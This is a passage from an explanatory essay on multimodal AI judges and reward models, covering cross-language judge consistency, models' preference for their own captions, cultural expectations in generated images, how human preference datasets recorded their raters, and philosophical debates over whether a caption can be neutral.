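The strongest judges were much more consistent. GPT-5 chose the labeled winner in 81.7% of the English pairs and 80.6% of the Kazakh ones. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model, fell from 69.6% in English to 62.0% in Kazakh. Some of that drop may come from translation. When the researchers used the weakest of their three translation models, Qwen3-VL-32B's average over all languages fell from 68.8% to 58.1%.

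The benchmark's labels were carried over from English, so it tests whether a judge is consistent across languages, not whether it matches local taste. If Kazakh speakers preferred the other answer to an open-ended question, a judge that agreed with them would lose points. This is appropriate for hallucinations, because a description that mentions an inscription missing from the image is wrong in any language. But when both descriptions are accurate, a perfect score would mean that the judge applied the original raters' preferences in every language.

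The results by task suggest that judges struggle most with such cases. GPT-5 agreed with the labels on 83.6% of pairs about hallucinations and 87.7% of those about mathematics, but on only 60.9% of general requests. General requests may simply be harder to judge, but they are also the kind for which more than one answer can reasonably be preferred.

### A preference for familiar captions

A judge's standards can also come from its own habits as a captioner. In *MM-JudgeBias*, judges tended to score their own answers higher than those of other models. However, a model could also give its own captions high scores because they are good. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tried to separate bias from quality in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*.

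They had 12 models each write a one-sentence English caption for 4,500 photographs. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human reference captions and once without, which produced about 1.3 million scores. The researchers averaged the scores for every pairing of captioner and judge and made two adjustments:

1. They gave every judge's averages the same mean and spread, which removes differences in strictness.
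2. For each captioner, they measured how far each judge's adjusted score was from the average of all 12 judges, in standard deviations. This removes differences in quality that the judges generally recognize.

A positive number for a model's own captions means that it rated them more favorably than the judges did on average, after accounting for how strict it usually is. All 12 models had positive numbers, with and without references. With references, they ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, close to the maximum of about 3.3 possible with 12 judges. The number measures how much a judge stands out from the others, so a small difference in points can produce a high value if the other judges agree closely.

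One of Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions mistook some wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the photograph. Most judges scored it below their own averages, but Gemini gave it the highest possible score.

Related models also favored one another. LLaVA-1.5 gave relatively high scores to captions by LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, two later models that inherited parts of its training. Among four models connected to Alibaba's Qwen family, the judge favored the other model in 9 of the 12 possible pairings. The researchers suggest that judges may give higher scores to text they would be likely to produce themselves.

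If that is correct, a model's perceptual default can become its standard for judging captions without any instruction. A model that habitually starts with the main object would assign higher probability to captions that do the same, and would score them higher. The risk is greatest in systems such as *ClaimDiff-RL*, where one model both wrote the reference captions and judged the results. The experiment used only English captions and did not examine which descriptive habits the judges rewarded.

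Combining judges reduced the effect. In the version without references, GPT-4o scored 1.08 for its own captions, while a weighted combination of five models scored 0.15 on the same kind of measure. The combination agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did. But Koyama and colleagues chose its weights to match human ratings in one existing dataset, so it reflects those raters' standards rather than a single model's.

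### Unstated expectations about generated images

Developers also use multimodal judges to score generated images, and people may expect these images to show things the prompt does not mention. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia et al., 2025) gives the example of a bride and groom exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding. Someone who knows such weddings would also expect a sacred fire and a priest.

Four image generators produced 3,637 pictures from 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries. Three people from the relevant country rated each picture, and they gave less than full marks for matching the prompt 44% of the time. In 68% of those cases they said the picture missed something stated in the prompt, and in 49% they said it missed an unstated expectation. Some ratings cited both.

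In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of the comments concerned things the prompt had stated. Raters in Japan and Iran mostly complained about things it had not stated, such as missing rituals, clothing or local settings. They may pay more attention to context, but they were also rating different pictures, and the generators may have made more mistakes of this kind with Japanese and Iranian scenes.

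Nayak and colleagues then compared the ratings with the scores of several automatic judges. The correlations included:

| Compared with a human rater | Match with the prompt | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Another human rater | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| VIEScore, a method that prompts GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model underlying UnifiedReward | 0.17 | 0.14 |

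The researchers conclude that existing metrics correlate poorly with human judgments of cultural alignment. This is a little harsh for the match with the prompt, where UnifiedReward's agreement with people came fairly close to the agreement between two people. UnifiedReward also did much better than the model it was built from, although its training data did not focus on culture, so general training in judging seems to help.

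The low agreement among people from the same country may be the more striking result. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 for how well images matched the prompt, far below the values in VOIR DIRE. Nayak and colleagues recruited at least 25 raters in each country and suggest that a more varied group naturally agrees less. The high agreement within VOIR DIRE's five-member pools may partly reflect how similar the members were.

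A judge can also give a reasonable score for the wrong reasons. VIEScore explains its scores, and the researchers had four language models rate how well its explanations matched the human raters' complaints. The average rating was 2.19 out of 5. Giving VIEScore the guidelines written for the human raters raised the average only to 2.37, and VIEScore's correlation with people's ratings of the match rose from 0.30 to 0.32.

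The study can't show which culture's opinions a judge favors when cultures disagree, because only people from the country in the prompt rated each picture. A judge could match Iranian opinions of Iranian scenes fairly well and still favor one country's taste when Iranians and Canadians disagree about the same image.

### A reward model trained on cultural ratings

Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, used the CulturalFrames ratings to train a reward model. They paired images from the same prompt and used the Bradley-Terry formula to train Phi-3.5-vision, a small vision-language model, to give the image with the better human rating a higher score.

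The model differs from the usual design in two main ways. A fixed instruction tells it to consider family relations, greetings, dining etiquette, religious practices and festivals, and to penalize generic stereotypes. An added component lets the model revisit its early image features just before scoring, because small details such as utensils can get lost in later layers. In one example, the model gave a lower score to a picture of feijoada, a Brazilian black bean stew, that seemed to contain green peas.

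The reward model ranked 83.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 76.8% for the existing metric VQAScore and 72.5% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy fell to 74.7% without the fixed instruction. However, Chang and Chen removed the instruction only during testing, so some of the drop may come from giving the model a prompt unlike those it was trained on.

The comparison favors the new model in other ways. It was trained on ratings from the same collection, while the other judges were not. The researchers also removed the roughly 9% of pairs with the closest ratings, leaving 3,323. They reserved only about 15% of those for testing, or roughly 500 pairs, so the margin of error is about three percentage points. One prompt can supply several pairs, and the test would have been easier still if pairs from the same prompt were in both the training and test data.

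The result shows that a small model can learn some of what people in ten countries expect from pictures of their own customs. But like other Bradley-Terry reward models, it gives each picture a single score for everyone.

### Large figures or large backgrounds

People may also prefer different compositions. *Background check* (Atilla, Klomberg and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which Americans preferred pictures with large figures and small backgrounds, while East Asians preferred the opposite. *Aesthetic Preferences for Eastern and Western Traditional Visual Art* describes a related study of paintings from the 15th to the 19th century, in which East Asian artists placed the horizon higher and made their sitters smaller than Western artists did. Landscapes drawn by present-day adults showed a similar difference.

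These findings resemble the descriptions of the underwater scenes, in which Japanese participants said more about the background. One explanation is that people come to like the kinds of pictures they grow up with. A judge trained mostly on one culture's choices might then give higher scores to that culture's compositions, even when two pictures show the same things equally well.

But the pattern does not hold for all kinds of pictures. Atilla and colleagues examined 6,716 panels from 60 comics, ten each from Japan, China, Russia, Nigeria, Spain and the United States. The Spanish comics showed a recognizable setting behind the characters more often than the Chinese and Japanese ones, and the American comics did so more often than the Japanese ones. Japanese comics also had empty backgrounds more often than Spanish ones. The researchers had expected the Japanese and Chinese comics to contain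 more detailed backgrounds than the American and Spanish ones.

They suggest that East Asian readers may need fewer reminders of the setting because they remember it better. This is possible, but the same theory can then explain both more background and less, so it gives a developer little help in predicting which of two images a Japanese rater would choose. Russian comics drawn in the style of Japanese manga used backgrounds much as the Japanese ones did, so artistic convention may matter at least as much as attention.

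### Clicks in ten countries

Online shops have much larger records of which pictures people respond to. In *GeoReward*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected about a million pairs of advertising images from an e-commerce platform, covering ten countries. Both images in a pair show the same product, and the data include how often shoppers who saw each image clicked on it.

When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL which of two images would do better in a given country, it often gave the same answer whatever the country. They attribute this to the country's name being only a word or two in a prompt full of product details and image features. The personas in VOIR DIRE also relied on a few words to change a judge's standards, and they too had a limited effect.

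GeoReward gives the country more influence in three ways. Before training, it searches that country's records for similar products and uses their click rates to predict the winner. Inside the model, a small network turns the country's name into two sets of numbers that scale and shift the image features, so the same picture produces different features for Korea and France. During training, GeoReward adds a penalty when the model makes a mistake while giving too little weight to the country, the product or the images.

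Liu and colleagues report that this improved accuracy by more than 15.75%. They all work for Alibaba, which runs the platform and plans to use the method in its advertising. The result suggests that a judge can learn to vary its judgments by country if its training data contain enough local choices, which the prompts in VOIR DIRE did not supply.

Clicks are a narrow measure of what people value. Someone may click on a picture because it is strange or misleading, and the shoppers on one platform don't represent a whole country. The researchers also used GeoReward's scores to train a vision-language model to design backgrounds for product images. If a stereotyped setting attracted more clicks in some country, this training would make the model more likely to produce such settings.

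## What human raters would have contributed

GeoReward could learn national differences because every click in its data came from a known country. The best-known human preference datasets for images rarely include the rater's country. A developer who replaces human raters with a model loses only the information their judgments would have contained, which depends on who the raters were and what they could express.

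### Who the raters were

For LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They publish the instructions and several worked examples but do not describe the workers. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail how annotators corrected answers, but its account of the data collection omits how many annotators there were and where they lived. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 annotators produce over 120,000 comparisons, with support from eight researchers with academic backgrounds and strong English.

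The larger human datasets compare generated images instead of answers. For *ImageReward* (2023), a professional annotation company helped recruit the raters, most of whom had at least a college-level education. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web application where people wrote their own prompts and chose between the resulting images. In *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), Wu, Hao and colleagues hired contractors to rank images for a dataset called HPD v2. Ma, Shui and colleagues extended it into HPD v3 in *HPSv3* (2025).

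| Dataset | Raters | Background reported |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | Mechanical Turk workers | None |
| RLHF-V | Annotators, number not stated | None |
| MM-RLHF | Over 50 annotators and 8 experts | The experts' English and academic training |
| ImageReward | Recruits of an annotation company | Mostly college-educated |
| Pick-a-Pic | 6,394 web users | None |
| HPD v2 | 57 contractors | Gender, age, education and employment |
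| HPD v3 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair | Agreement with professional artists |

HPD v2 has the fullest description of its raters, but it omits their country and language. The contractors earned 20 to 25 yuan an hour, and their guidelines warned that machine translation could garble names in the prompts, so most of them probably lived in China and read the prompts in Chinese. Only seven of the 57 contractors were 35 or older.

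In the training part of HPD v2, a single labeler ranked each group of four images, and each of the 50 labelers ranked an average of about 2,150 of the 107,515 groups. Wu and colleagues did not record who ranked which group, so nobody can check whether some labelers had consistently different tastes. They acknowledge that it is usually hard to tell whether differing choices come from noise or from different aesthetic standards.

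Pick-a-Pic drew on far more people, but they were users who had heard about an image generator on Twitter, Facebook, Discord or Reddit and wanted to try it. Kirstain and colleagues did keep an anonymous identifier for each user, which *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used to fit separate preferences for the 631 users with the most comparisons. With these identifiers, researchers can study how individuals differ, but not whether those differences follow nationality or language.

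### What the task allowed raters to express

Even a diverse group of raters can contribute only what the task lets them record. RLHF-V's annotators corrected an average of 2.65 false passages per answer, mostly about objects, positions and numbers. An annotator who would have described a different part of the scene had no obvious way to show it. Replacing these annotators with a model might reduce accuracy, but it would remove little diversity of viewpoint.

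Yu and colleagues chose corrections partly because annotators often could not agree on which of two long answers was better. They divide the difference between a better and a worse answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.$$

Here $Y_p$ is the behavior people truly prefer, $Y_s$ is a superficial pattern unrelated to human judgment, and $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. The equation has no term for behavior that some people prefer and others don't, so it fits poorly when both answers are true.

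Instructions can also settle questions of taste in advance. Wu and colleagues asked labelers to consider "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", but told them to rank a more attractive, better-made image above one that matched the prompt more closely. In their example, a well-drawn cat with elf ears ranks above a distorted cat with the horns the prompt requested. A labeler who cared more about the horns would have had to ignore the guidelines to rank the second cat higher.

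The worked examples for LLaVA-RLHF also taught a standard, and one of them contradicts itself. It labels the first of two answers about a sleeping cat as having fewer hallucinations, but its explanation describes a mistake in the first answer and none in the second. If the workers saw the example as printed, some may have learned the reverse of the intended rule.

In MM-RLHF, annotators scored answers on helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics and gave written reasons. The guidelines reserved the highest accuracy rating for answers with useful additional details, so they favored fuller descriptions, as many automatic rewards do. When several answers were equally good, annotators deliberately added errors to one of them to create the rejected answer in a pair. Such a pair teaches a model to avoid the error but doesn't show which of the good answers people might have preferred.

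HPD v3 had the strictest screening. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, and prospective annotators had to give the expected answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each new pair, and Ma and colleagues trained their reward model only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' shared choice exceeded 95%. Choices by users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, did not go through this procedure.

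Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in HPD v2. Some of the improvement must come from removing careless raters and pairs too similar to choose between. But the same screening would also exclude careful raters whose taste differed from the artists' and images that divided the remaining raters. A reward model trained on the result could be as narrow as a single model judge, despite the number of people involved.

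### Differences between individuals and between groups

Raters can disagree because individuals, even within one community, have different tastes, or because communities have different standards. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built the DIVE dataset to study both kinds of disagreement about the safety of generated images. They recruited 23 to 25 raters for each of 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnic categories.

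The 637 people who remained after quality checks each saw about 50 of 1,000 images, along with the prompts that had produced them. They rated on five-point scales how harmful each image was to them and how harmful others would find it. They could also comment, and the dataset contains 5,372 comments.

Overall agreement among raters was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. Their backgrounds explained only a little of the disagreement. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score for personal harm than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest.

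Combining categories revealed somewhat more cohesive groups. Among Black raters aged 18 to 27, agreement within the group was 1.39 times as high as agreement with outsiders. But if agreement with outsiders were 0.24, agreement within the group would be only 0.33, and its members would still disagree a great deal.

Small average differences between rater groups can still change decisions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then averaging each panel's scores. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters were each likely to flag 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that the other panel would have passed.

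The wording of the question also mattered. When raters judged harm to others instead of harm to themselves, the probability fell from 0.57 to 0.53 for Black and White raters and from 0.55 to 0.52 for women and men. People seem to agree more about what others would find harmful than about what harms them personally. A preference task that asks raters to judge for people in general may therefore hide some differences between groups.

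DIVE provides little evidence about national cultures because all its raters lived in the United States or Britain and spoke fluent English. Its ethnic categories are also broad, with Middle Eastern participants counted as East Asian. The researchers favored images that earlier reviewers had disagreed about, so 0.24 does not estimate how much people disagree about ordinary pictures.

Those earlier reviewers included five raters trained in safety policy for each image. Compared with DIVE's raters, these trained raters and two automatic safety classifiers often failed to flag biased images. The researchers did not have the trained raters' demographic details, so they could not tell whether training or background explained the difference.

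Background mattered far more in VOIR DIRE than in DIVE. But VOIR DIRE's designers chose questions they expected to divide Americans and Chinese people, while DIVE's designers looked for images that divided reviewers in general. The effect of background therefore depends on the question as well as the groups.

PRISM provides some evidence from text. It records conversations between language models and people in different countries, often about controversial subjects, along with the people's ratings of the answers and details of their backgrounds. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM data from Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa.

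A general reward model correctly predicted these participants' choices 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 52% in Mexico to 64% in South Africa. When Oh and colleagues trained the model further on each country's own choices, average accuracy rose to 62%, although it fell slightly in South Africa. Some of the gain may come from learning about PRISM's conversations, because the comparison did not include a model trained on an equal amount of PRISM data from another country.

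The general model disagreed with about 41% of the participants' verdicts, but much of that disagreement may not be cultural. It could come from individual taste or, as Oh and colleagues note, from inconsistent ratings.

### How pooling can erase a minority

Recruiting people from several groups does not preserve their views if the developer then combines all the verdicts. Suppose 70% of raters belong to a group that prefers output A to output B with a probability of 0.8, and the other 30% belong to a group that prefers A with a probability of only 0.2. The pooled rate is

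$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference rate $p$ corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(p/(1-p))$:

| Raters | Probability of preferring A | Reward gap in favor of A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Minority | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Pooled | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A reward model trained on the pooled verdicts scores A moderately higher for everyone. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimum would multiply the odds in A's favor by about 134. A model that always gave A would match the majority's choices 80% of the time and the minority's 20%.

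Balancing the groups would not solve this. If each made up half of the raters, the pooled rate would be 50% and the reward model would score A and B equally, although each group clearly preferred one of them.

Filtering out pairs on which raters disagree would favor the majority further. If ten people drawn at random from the original pool judged the pair, at least nine would make the same choice only about 6% of the time. A developer who kept only cases with that much agreement would discard most pairs of this kind, and about 98% of those that remained would favor A.

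Nobody could detect the two groups from the pooled rate alone. But if the dataset identified each rater and included many choices from each, a developer could look for raters who consistently chose differently from the rest. Background information could then help show whether those raters shared a country, language or age group.

### What a model judge loses and saves

Replacing HPD v2's contractors with a model would lose little recorded variation, because most of the dataset has one verdict per item and none of it shows who gave the verdict. Replacing DIVE's raters would lose much more. Rastogi and colleagues tested a small substitute, a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. Its scores almost didn't correlate with people's (0.02), but the correlation rose to 0.23 when the prompt described the group the model should represent. The rise was similar for every broad category, so it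 may have come from the fuller prompt more than from information about any particular group. Larger models may do better.

People can also explain an unusual verdict, which helps to distinguish a different opinion from carelessness. Wu and colleagues sometimes hired candidates whose rankings differed from the checkers' if they could justify their choices. In DIVE, reviewers looked more closely at raters who had marked more than 35 images as harmless, and substantive comments could keep a rater's data from being discarded.

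Model judges can also produce explanations, but earlier tests found that these often did not match people's complaints. Human reasons may also be changed before a reward model is trained on them. Zhang and colleagues found that training directly on MM-RLHF's brief written reasons did not significantly improve performance, so they had GPT-4o expand the reasons before training.

A person can also decline to judge. DIVE let raters answer "unsure" and state that they lacked the relevant cultural context. MM-RLHF's annotators recognized that a geometry problem gave too little information to be solved, while GPT-4o, as the judge, ranked an incorrect solution first. Newer judges might detect the missing information, but developers still have to give them a way to abstain.

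Human raters can also tie a verdict to a known population, but only if they belong to it. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict which images Pick-a-Pic's users had chosen. These raters scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 70.5% for a model trained on other choices from the same website. With only 500 test cases, the difference between the raters and the model could be due to chance. But the result suggests that a model trained on a population's choices may represent that population at least as well as outsiders do.

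Using models instead of human raters saves a lot of work. Raters for MM-RLHF took more than eight minutes on average to judge each long question about images, so the 9,575 questions of this type required nearly 1,300 hours. A model can judge them in parallel, including in languages for which a developer has no raters.

A model judge can apply one standard more consistently than a group of people. In HPD v2's test set, agreement between labelers ranged from 62% to 93%, depending on which two generators had made the images. But a consistent judge gives one answer even when people want different things from a picture.

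Human judgments on questions of taste are more useful if the dataset records who made them. Recording an anonymous identifier, country and first language for each rater would have added very little to the cost of 1,300 hours of annotation.

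## Whether a description can be neutral, and whose default is justified

If a dataset records each rater's country and first language, a developer can tell whose defaults it contains. The developer still has to decide which defaults the model should follow when users give no instructions. That decision would be unnecessary if a picture could be described neutrally, without favoring anyone's sense of what matters. Philosophers have long argued about whether knowledge can be free of a viewpoint, mostly with science in mind, but much of the argument also applies to captions.

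### Accuracy does not settle relevance

Suppose 20 separate statements about a photograph are true and a caption has room for five. There are 15,504 ways to choose the five, all accurate. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen called this "description as choice".

The sociologist Max Weber made a similar point about social science in 1904. According to *Scientific Objectivity*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber thought social reality was too complex to describe completely, so researchers have to choose what to describe, and they use their values to judge what is significant. Weber did not think this made the findings subjective, because once researchers settle on a question, the answer about causes should hold for anyone who seeks the truth. Calling something significant also does not mean approving of it.

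People from any culture can check whether a man in a photograph is holding a newspaper, but they can't determine from the photograph alone whether the newspaper should take one of the five places in the caption.

Choosing the five statements at random would not avoid the problem, because somebody first has to draw up the list of 20, and the odds change depending on whether "a man in a blue coat" counts as one statement or three. Random choice avoids favoring one culture's priorities only by ignoring relevance, so a coat button would have the same chance of being mentioned as a fire in the window behind it.

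### Stepping back from a viewpoint

Thomas Nagel's book *The View from Nowhere* (1986) is the best-known account of objectivity as detachment. In earlier lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), Nagel describes objectivity as a method of understanding in which people step back from their view of something and form a new one that includes the old view and its relation to the world. They can then treat the old view as an appearance and confirm or correct it. Repeating this can produce a still more objective view.

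For physical things, the process has three steps:

1. People realize that their perceptions result from things acting on their bodies.
2. They realize that the same things affect other objects and can exist unperceived, so their true nature may not resemble how they look.
3. They try to form an idea of that nature that does not depend on any kind of perceiver.

Colors, smells and tastes drop out at the third step. What remains is the structure that physics describes.

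The early steps can help a caption writer realize that a garment they were about to call strange is only unfamiliar, or that a boat that looks tiny may just be far away. But the full method would also remove a red coat's color from the caption, along with most of what readers want to know.

Stepping back from a habit of description also produces a statement about the habit, such as "Canadians say more about the fish, and Japanese people say more about the water." This statement is more objective than either group's descriptions. It belongs in a dataset's documentation, but it does not describe the video for a user.

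Nagel accepts that his method has limits, since not everything is easier to understand from further away and points of view are themselves part of reality. Bernard Williams explains in *A Passion for the Beyond*, his London Review of Books review of the 1986 book, that an objective account describes a point of view from outside it. Nagel's method can therefore correct parochial mistakes in a caption, but there is no reason to expect everyone who uses it to arrive at the same caption.

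Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, suggests a weaker standard, by which a judgment is positionally objective if other people in the same position could confirm it. "The moon looks small from here" meets this standard, even though the moon is large. For Sen, a view from nowhere is constructed from many positions, which may not combine into a single clear view.

The ratings in VOIR DIRE come close to being positionally objective, because the American annotators largely agreed with one another, as did the Chinese annotators. But Sen also shows that if someone specifies a position in so much detail that it includes being terrified, even mistaking a rolled umbrella for a gun becomes positionally objective. A developer who defined each rater's position finely enough could make every rating correct in this sense, including the careless ones.

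### Located vision

In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), the feminist theorist and historian of science Donna Haraway rejects the ideal of a view from nowhere. She calls it a "god trick", the pretense of seeing everything without being anywhere. All vision works from a particular place with particular equipment, whether a human eye or a spy satellite. This is also true of a photograph, since somebody has pointed a camera with a certain lens in a certain direction.

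This does not make every account equally good. Haraway calls relativism the mirror twin of the god trick, because people who claim to see equally from every position also avoid answering for their own. She wants faithful accounts of a real world from people who acknowledge their position and accept criticism of it.

On this view, a developer should present a default caption as written from a particular viewpoint, and document which people or models wrote the training captions and what instructions they followed. Haraway also distrusts wholes built by "summing and subsuming parts", so by her reasoning, merging captions from seven languages would not produce a view from everywhere. Her complaint about making one language the standard for all translations fits COCO-35L well, because its captions in 34 languages contain what English speakers chose to mention.

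The theory is less helpful for choosing among viewpoints. Haraway expects people with less power to see some things more clearly, partly because they are more likely to recognize the god trick. But she also warns against romanticizing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more basic doubt about whether relying on particular social standpoints makes theories more reliable. Social position also matters more for some questions than others. It may affect how someone interprets a police officer's gesture, but probably not whether they can see a dog under a bench.

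### Criticism between perspectives

The philosopher Helen Longino treats objectivity as something that communities achieve. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), Longino argues that data alone never determine which theory is right. Scientists connect data to theories through background assumptions, and people with different assumptions can challenge them. Such criticism makes a community's conclusions more objective if the community meets four conditions. Each has a rough equivalent in a captioning project:

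| Longino's condition | Equivalent for captions |
|---|---|
| Public forums for criticism | Annotators and users can challenge the guidelines and the judge's verdicts |
| Uptake of criticism | Developers change the guidelines or the judge in response |
| Publicly recognized standards | The project states what its captions are for |
| Equality of intellectual authority | No group's objection fails merely because the group is small or lacks power |

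The pilots for Crossmodal-3600 met part of the second condition, but their purpose was to remove low-quality captions, not to let annotators dispute what quality means. Averaging the scores of several model judges meets even less of it, because the judges do not exchange reasons.

Longino also questions whether seemingly neutral standards are neutral. Scientists often favor simpler theories, and by one common standard a simpler theory explains things with fewer kinds of entity. Some feminist writers on science instead prefer theories that give equal standing to different kinds of entity. Data alone do not settle which preference is better. Conciseness and completeness play a similar role in judging captions, and developers should have to defend whichever they favor.

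The aim is that no set of assumptions "dominates simply by virtue of its commonality or invisibility". Longino's approach is the most practical of the three for a developer because it offers a procedure. It may still fail to produce one default caption, because two people looking at the same photograph may want to know different things, whereas scientists working on the same problem share at least some goals.

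### When noticing is a moral matter

Some omissions are worse than others. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch describes a woman who is always polite to her daughter-in-law but privately considers her common, noisy and juvenile. Suspecting that she is being snobbish and jealous, the woman makes herself look again and comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Her outward behavior doesn't change, but Murdoch thinks that her effort to see the younger woman justly is itself a moral activity.

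Lawrence Blum develops the idea in *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1994) with an example of two passengers seated on a train near a woman who is standing with heavy shopping bags. One passenger sees her without noticing her discomfort, while the other notices it at once. They differ morally before either considers giving up a seat, because people can't act on a reason they haven't noticed.

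"Passengers on a train, some of them standing" would be an accurate caption for that scene, but would leave out the person who needs help. Similarly, if a photograph showed a family dinner with a domestic worker in the doorway, captioners might routinely describe the family and the food and leave her out. If raters in every country preferred the caption without her, their agreement would show that the habit was common, but would not justify treating her as part of the background.

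Many differences in description have no such importance, and mentioning a cartoon fish before the water hardly seems a moral failing. Noticing more can also make a caption worse. The caption can be intrusive if it volunteers that a stranger looks poor or ill, and it can be wrong. The annotators for STAIR Captions had to leave out emotions. That rule prevents bad guesses about people's feelings, but it would also keep the discomfort of the woman on the train out of the caption.

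### What a disagreement over ratings shows

When raters disagree about whether something is good, one may be wrong, they may be applying different standards, or both may be right. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), examines the third possibility. A disagreement is faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake.

There is a short argument that this is impossible. If the claim is true, the second person believes something untrue, and if its negation is true, the first person does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken.

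Suppose an American and a Chinese rater disagree about whether a convenience-store meal is good enough for a celebration. The three diagnoses call for different responses:

| Diagnosis | What has happened | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One rater has a false belief, for example that the food is stale | Correct the rating |
| Difference of context | One means "good by American standards" and the other "good by Chinese standards", so they do not contradict each other | State the standard in the question |
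| Faultless disagreement | They contradict each other about the same claim, but neither is mistaken | Keep both ratings and record whose they are |

Kölbel argues against explaining all such cases as differences of context. Someone might prefer Matisse to Picasso on Monday and believe that Matisse is better. By Wednesday, after looking at more paintings, they think that belief was false, though they still think it true that they preferred Matisse on Monday. If "Matisse is better" meant the same as "I prefer Matisse", one could not have been false while the other was true.

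Kölbel therefore revises the principle about mistakes so that a person is mistaken when they believe something that is not true from their own perspective. The same claim can then be true from one rater's perspective and false from the other's, much as "it is raining" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday.

Under both the second and third diagnoses, a reward model needs a label $g$ for the standard or perspective, so $r(I,x,y)$ becomes $r_g(I,x,y)$. If the disagreement is an error, adding the label would preserve that error as a cultural preference.

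Disagreement alone does not establish relativism, the view that such claims are true only relative to a perspective. People can disagree about how many chairs are in a room, and at least one of them is wrong. An argument from disagreement to relativism must also show that neither side is mistaken. Kölbel claims only that disagreement without error is possible on some subjects, and accepts that even disputes about taste can involve errors, as when someone judges an actor's looks after forgetting what the actor looked like.

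Other philosophers deny that faultless disagreement requires relativism. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that faultless disagreement about matters of taste is compatible with a realist account of what such claims mean. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* defends a similar position about morality, provided that "faultless" is understood in terms of knowledge and justification. Two people could then both reason well from what they know, and one could still be wrong. Kölbel finds this kind of answer puzzling because it means that someone can have all the relevant evidence, make no error in reasoning and still end up with a false belief.

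Even if relativism were true, it would not settle which default a developer should choose. It would not imply that the developer should give all perspectives equal weight or each country its own standard, because those are moral claims that need their own defense.

Developers can test some disagreements by having raters exchange reasons. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to change its view. If learning that the shop's meals are fresh every morning ought to change the American's rating, the disagreement was not faultless. The test is imperfect because some raters will be stubborn and others will give in to be agreeable, but it can reveal disagreements that rest on missing information, which developers would miss if they labeled every split as cultural.

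### Five claims to the default

A model has to say something when a user asks only for a description, and five considerations compete to decide what.

The first justification for a default is majority taste. Choosing what most people prefer will satisfy the most users, which may be enough for minor matters such as punctuation or typical length. But the majority preference depends on whether the developer counts current users, speakers of a language or everyone in the world. Pooling preferences can also erase a minority's preference, and the same people may be outvoted every time.

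A second option is to describe images as the user's own community would, since people usually understand familiar terms and emphases more easily. But that community is hard to identify from language or location. Someone who writes in English may live in Lagos, and someone in Toronto may have grown up in Osaka. A community can also habitually overlook some people in an image, such as a domestic worker standing in a doorway.

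The people in the picture have a different kind of claim, because the description is about them. They usually know best what their clothes are called and what a ceremony means, but they have less authority over what the description should emphasize. Soldiers at a parade might want a caption about discipline and pride, but that would not entitle them to have the caption leave out the prisoners beside them.

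Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) helps explain why their concepts matter. Fricker discusses Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's unwanted advances. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, what had happened to her had no established name. She gave personal reasons for leaving, and her claim failed. Women who later met to discuss such experiences named them "sexual harassment".

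Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, which people suffer when a gap in shared concepts keeps them from understanding or explaining an important part of their experience, and the gap exists because their group had too little influence on those concepts. A missing English name for a stew would rarely be serious enough to qualify. The danger is greater if a judge treats a community's word for mistreatment or mourning as an unsupported interpretation and training then makes the model avoid it. This still differs somewhat from Wood's case, because the community already has the concept and only the judge lacks it.

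The fourth consideration is fitness for purpose, which often determines which description is better. A blind person choosing a coat in an online shop may need to know its color and fastenings. If they receive a photograph of a relative wearing that coat, who is there and how they look may matter more. Neither description is neutral, but each is better for its purpose, whatever most people prefer. Purpose helps less when someone sends a picture and asks only "Describe this."

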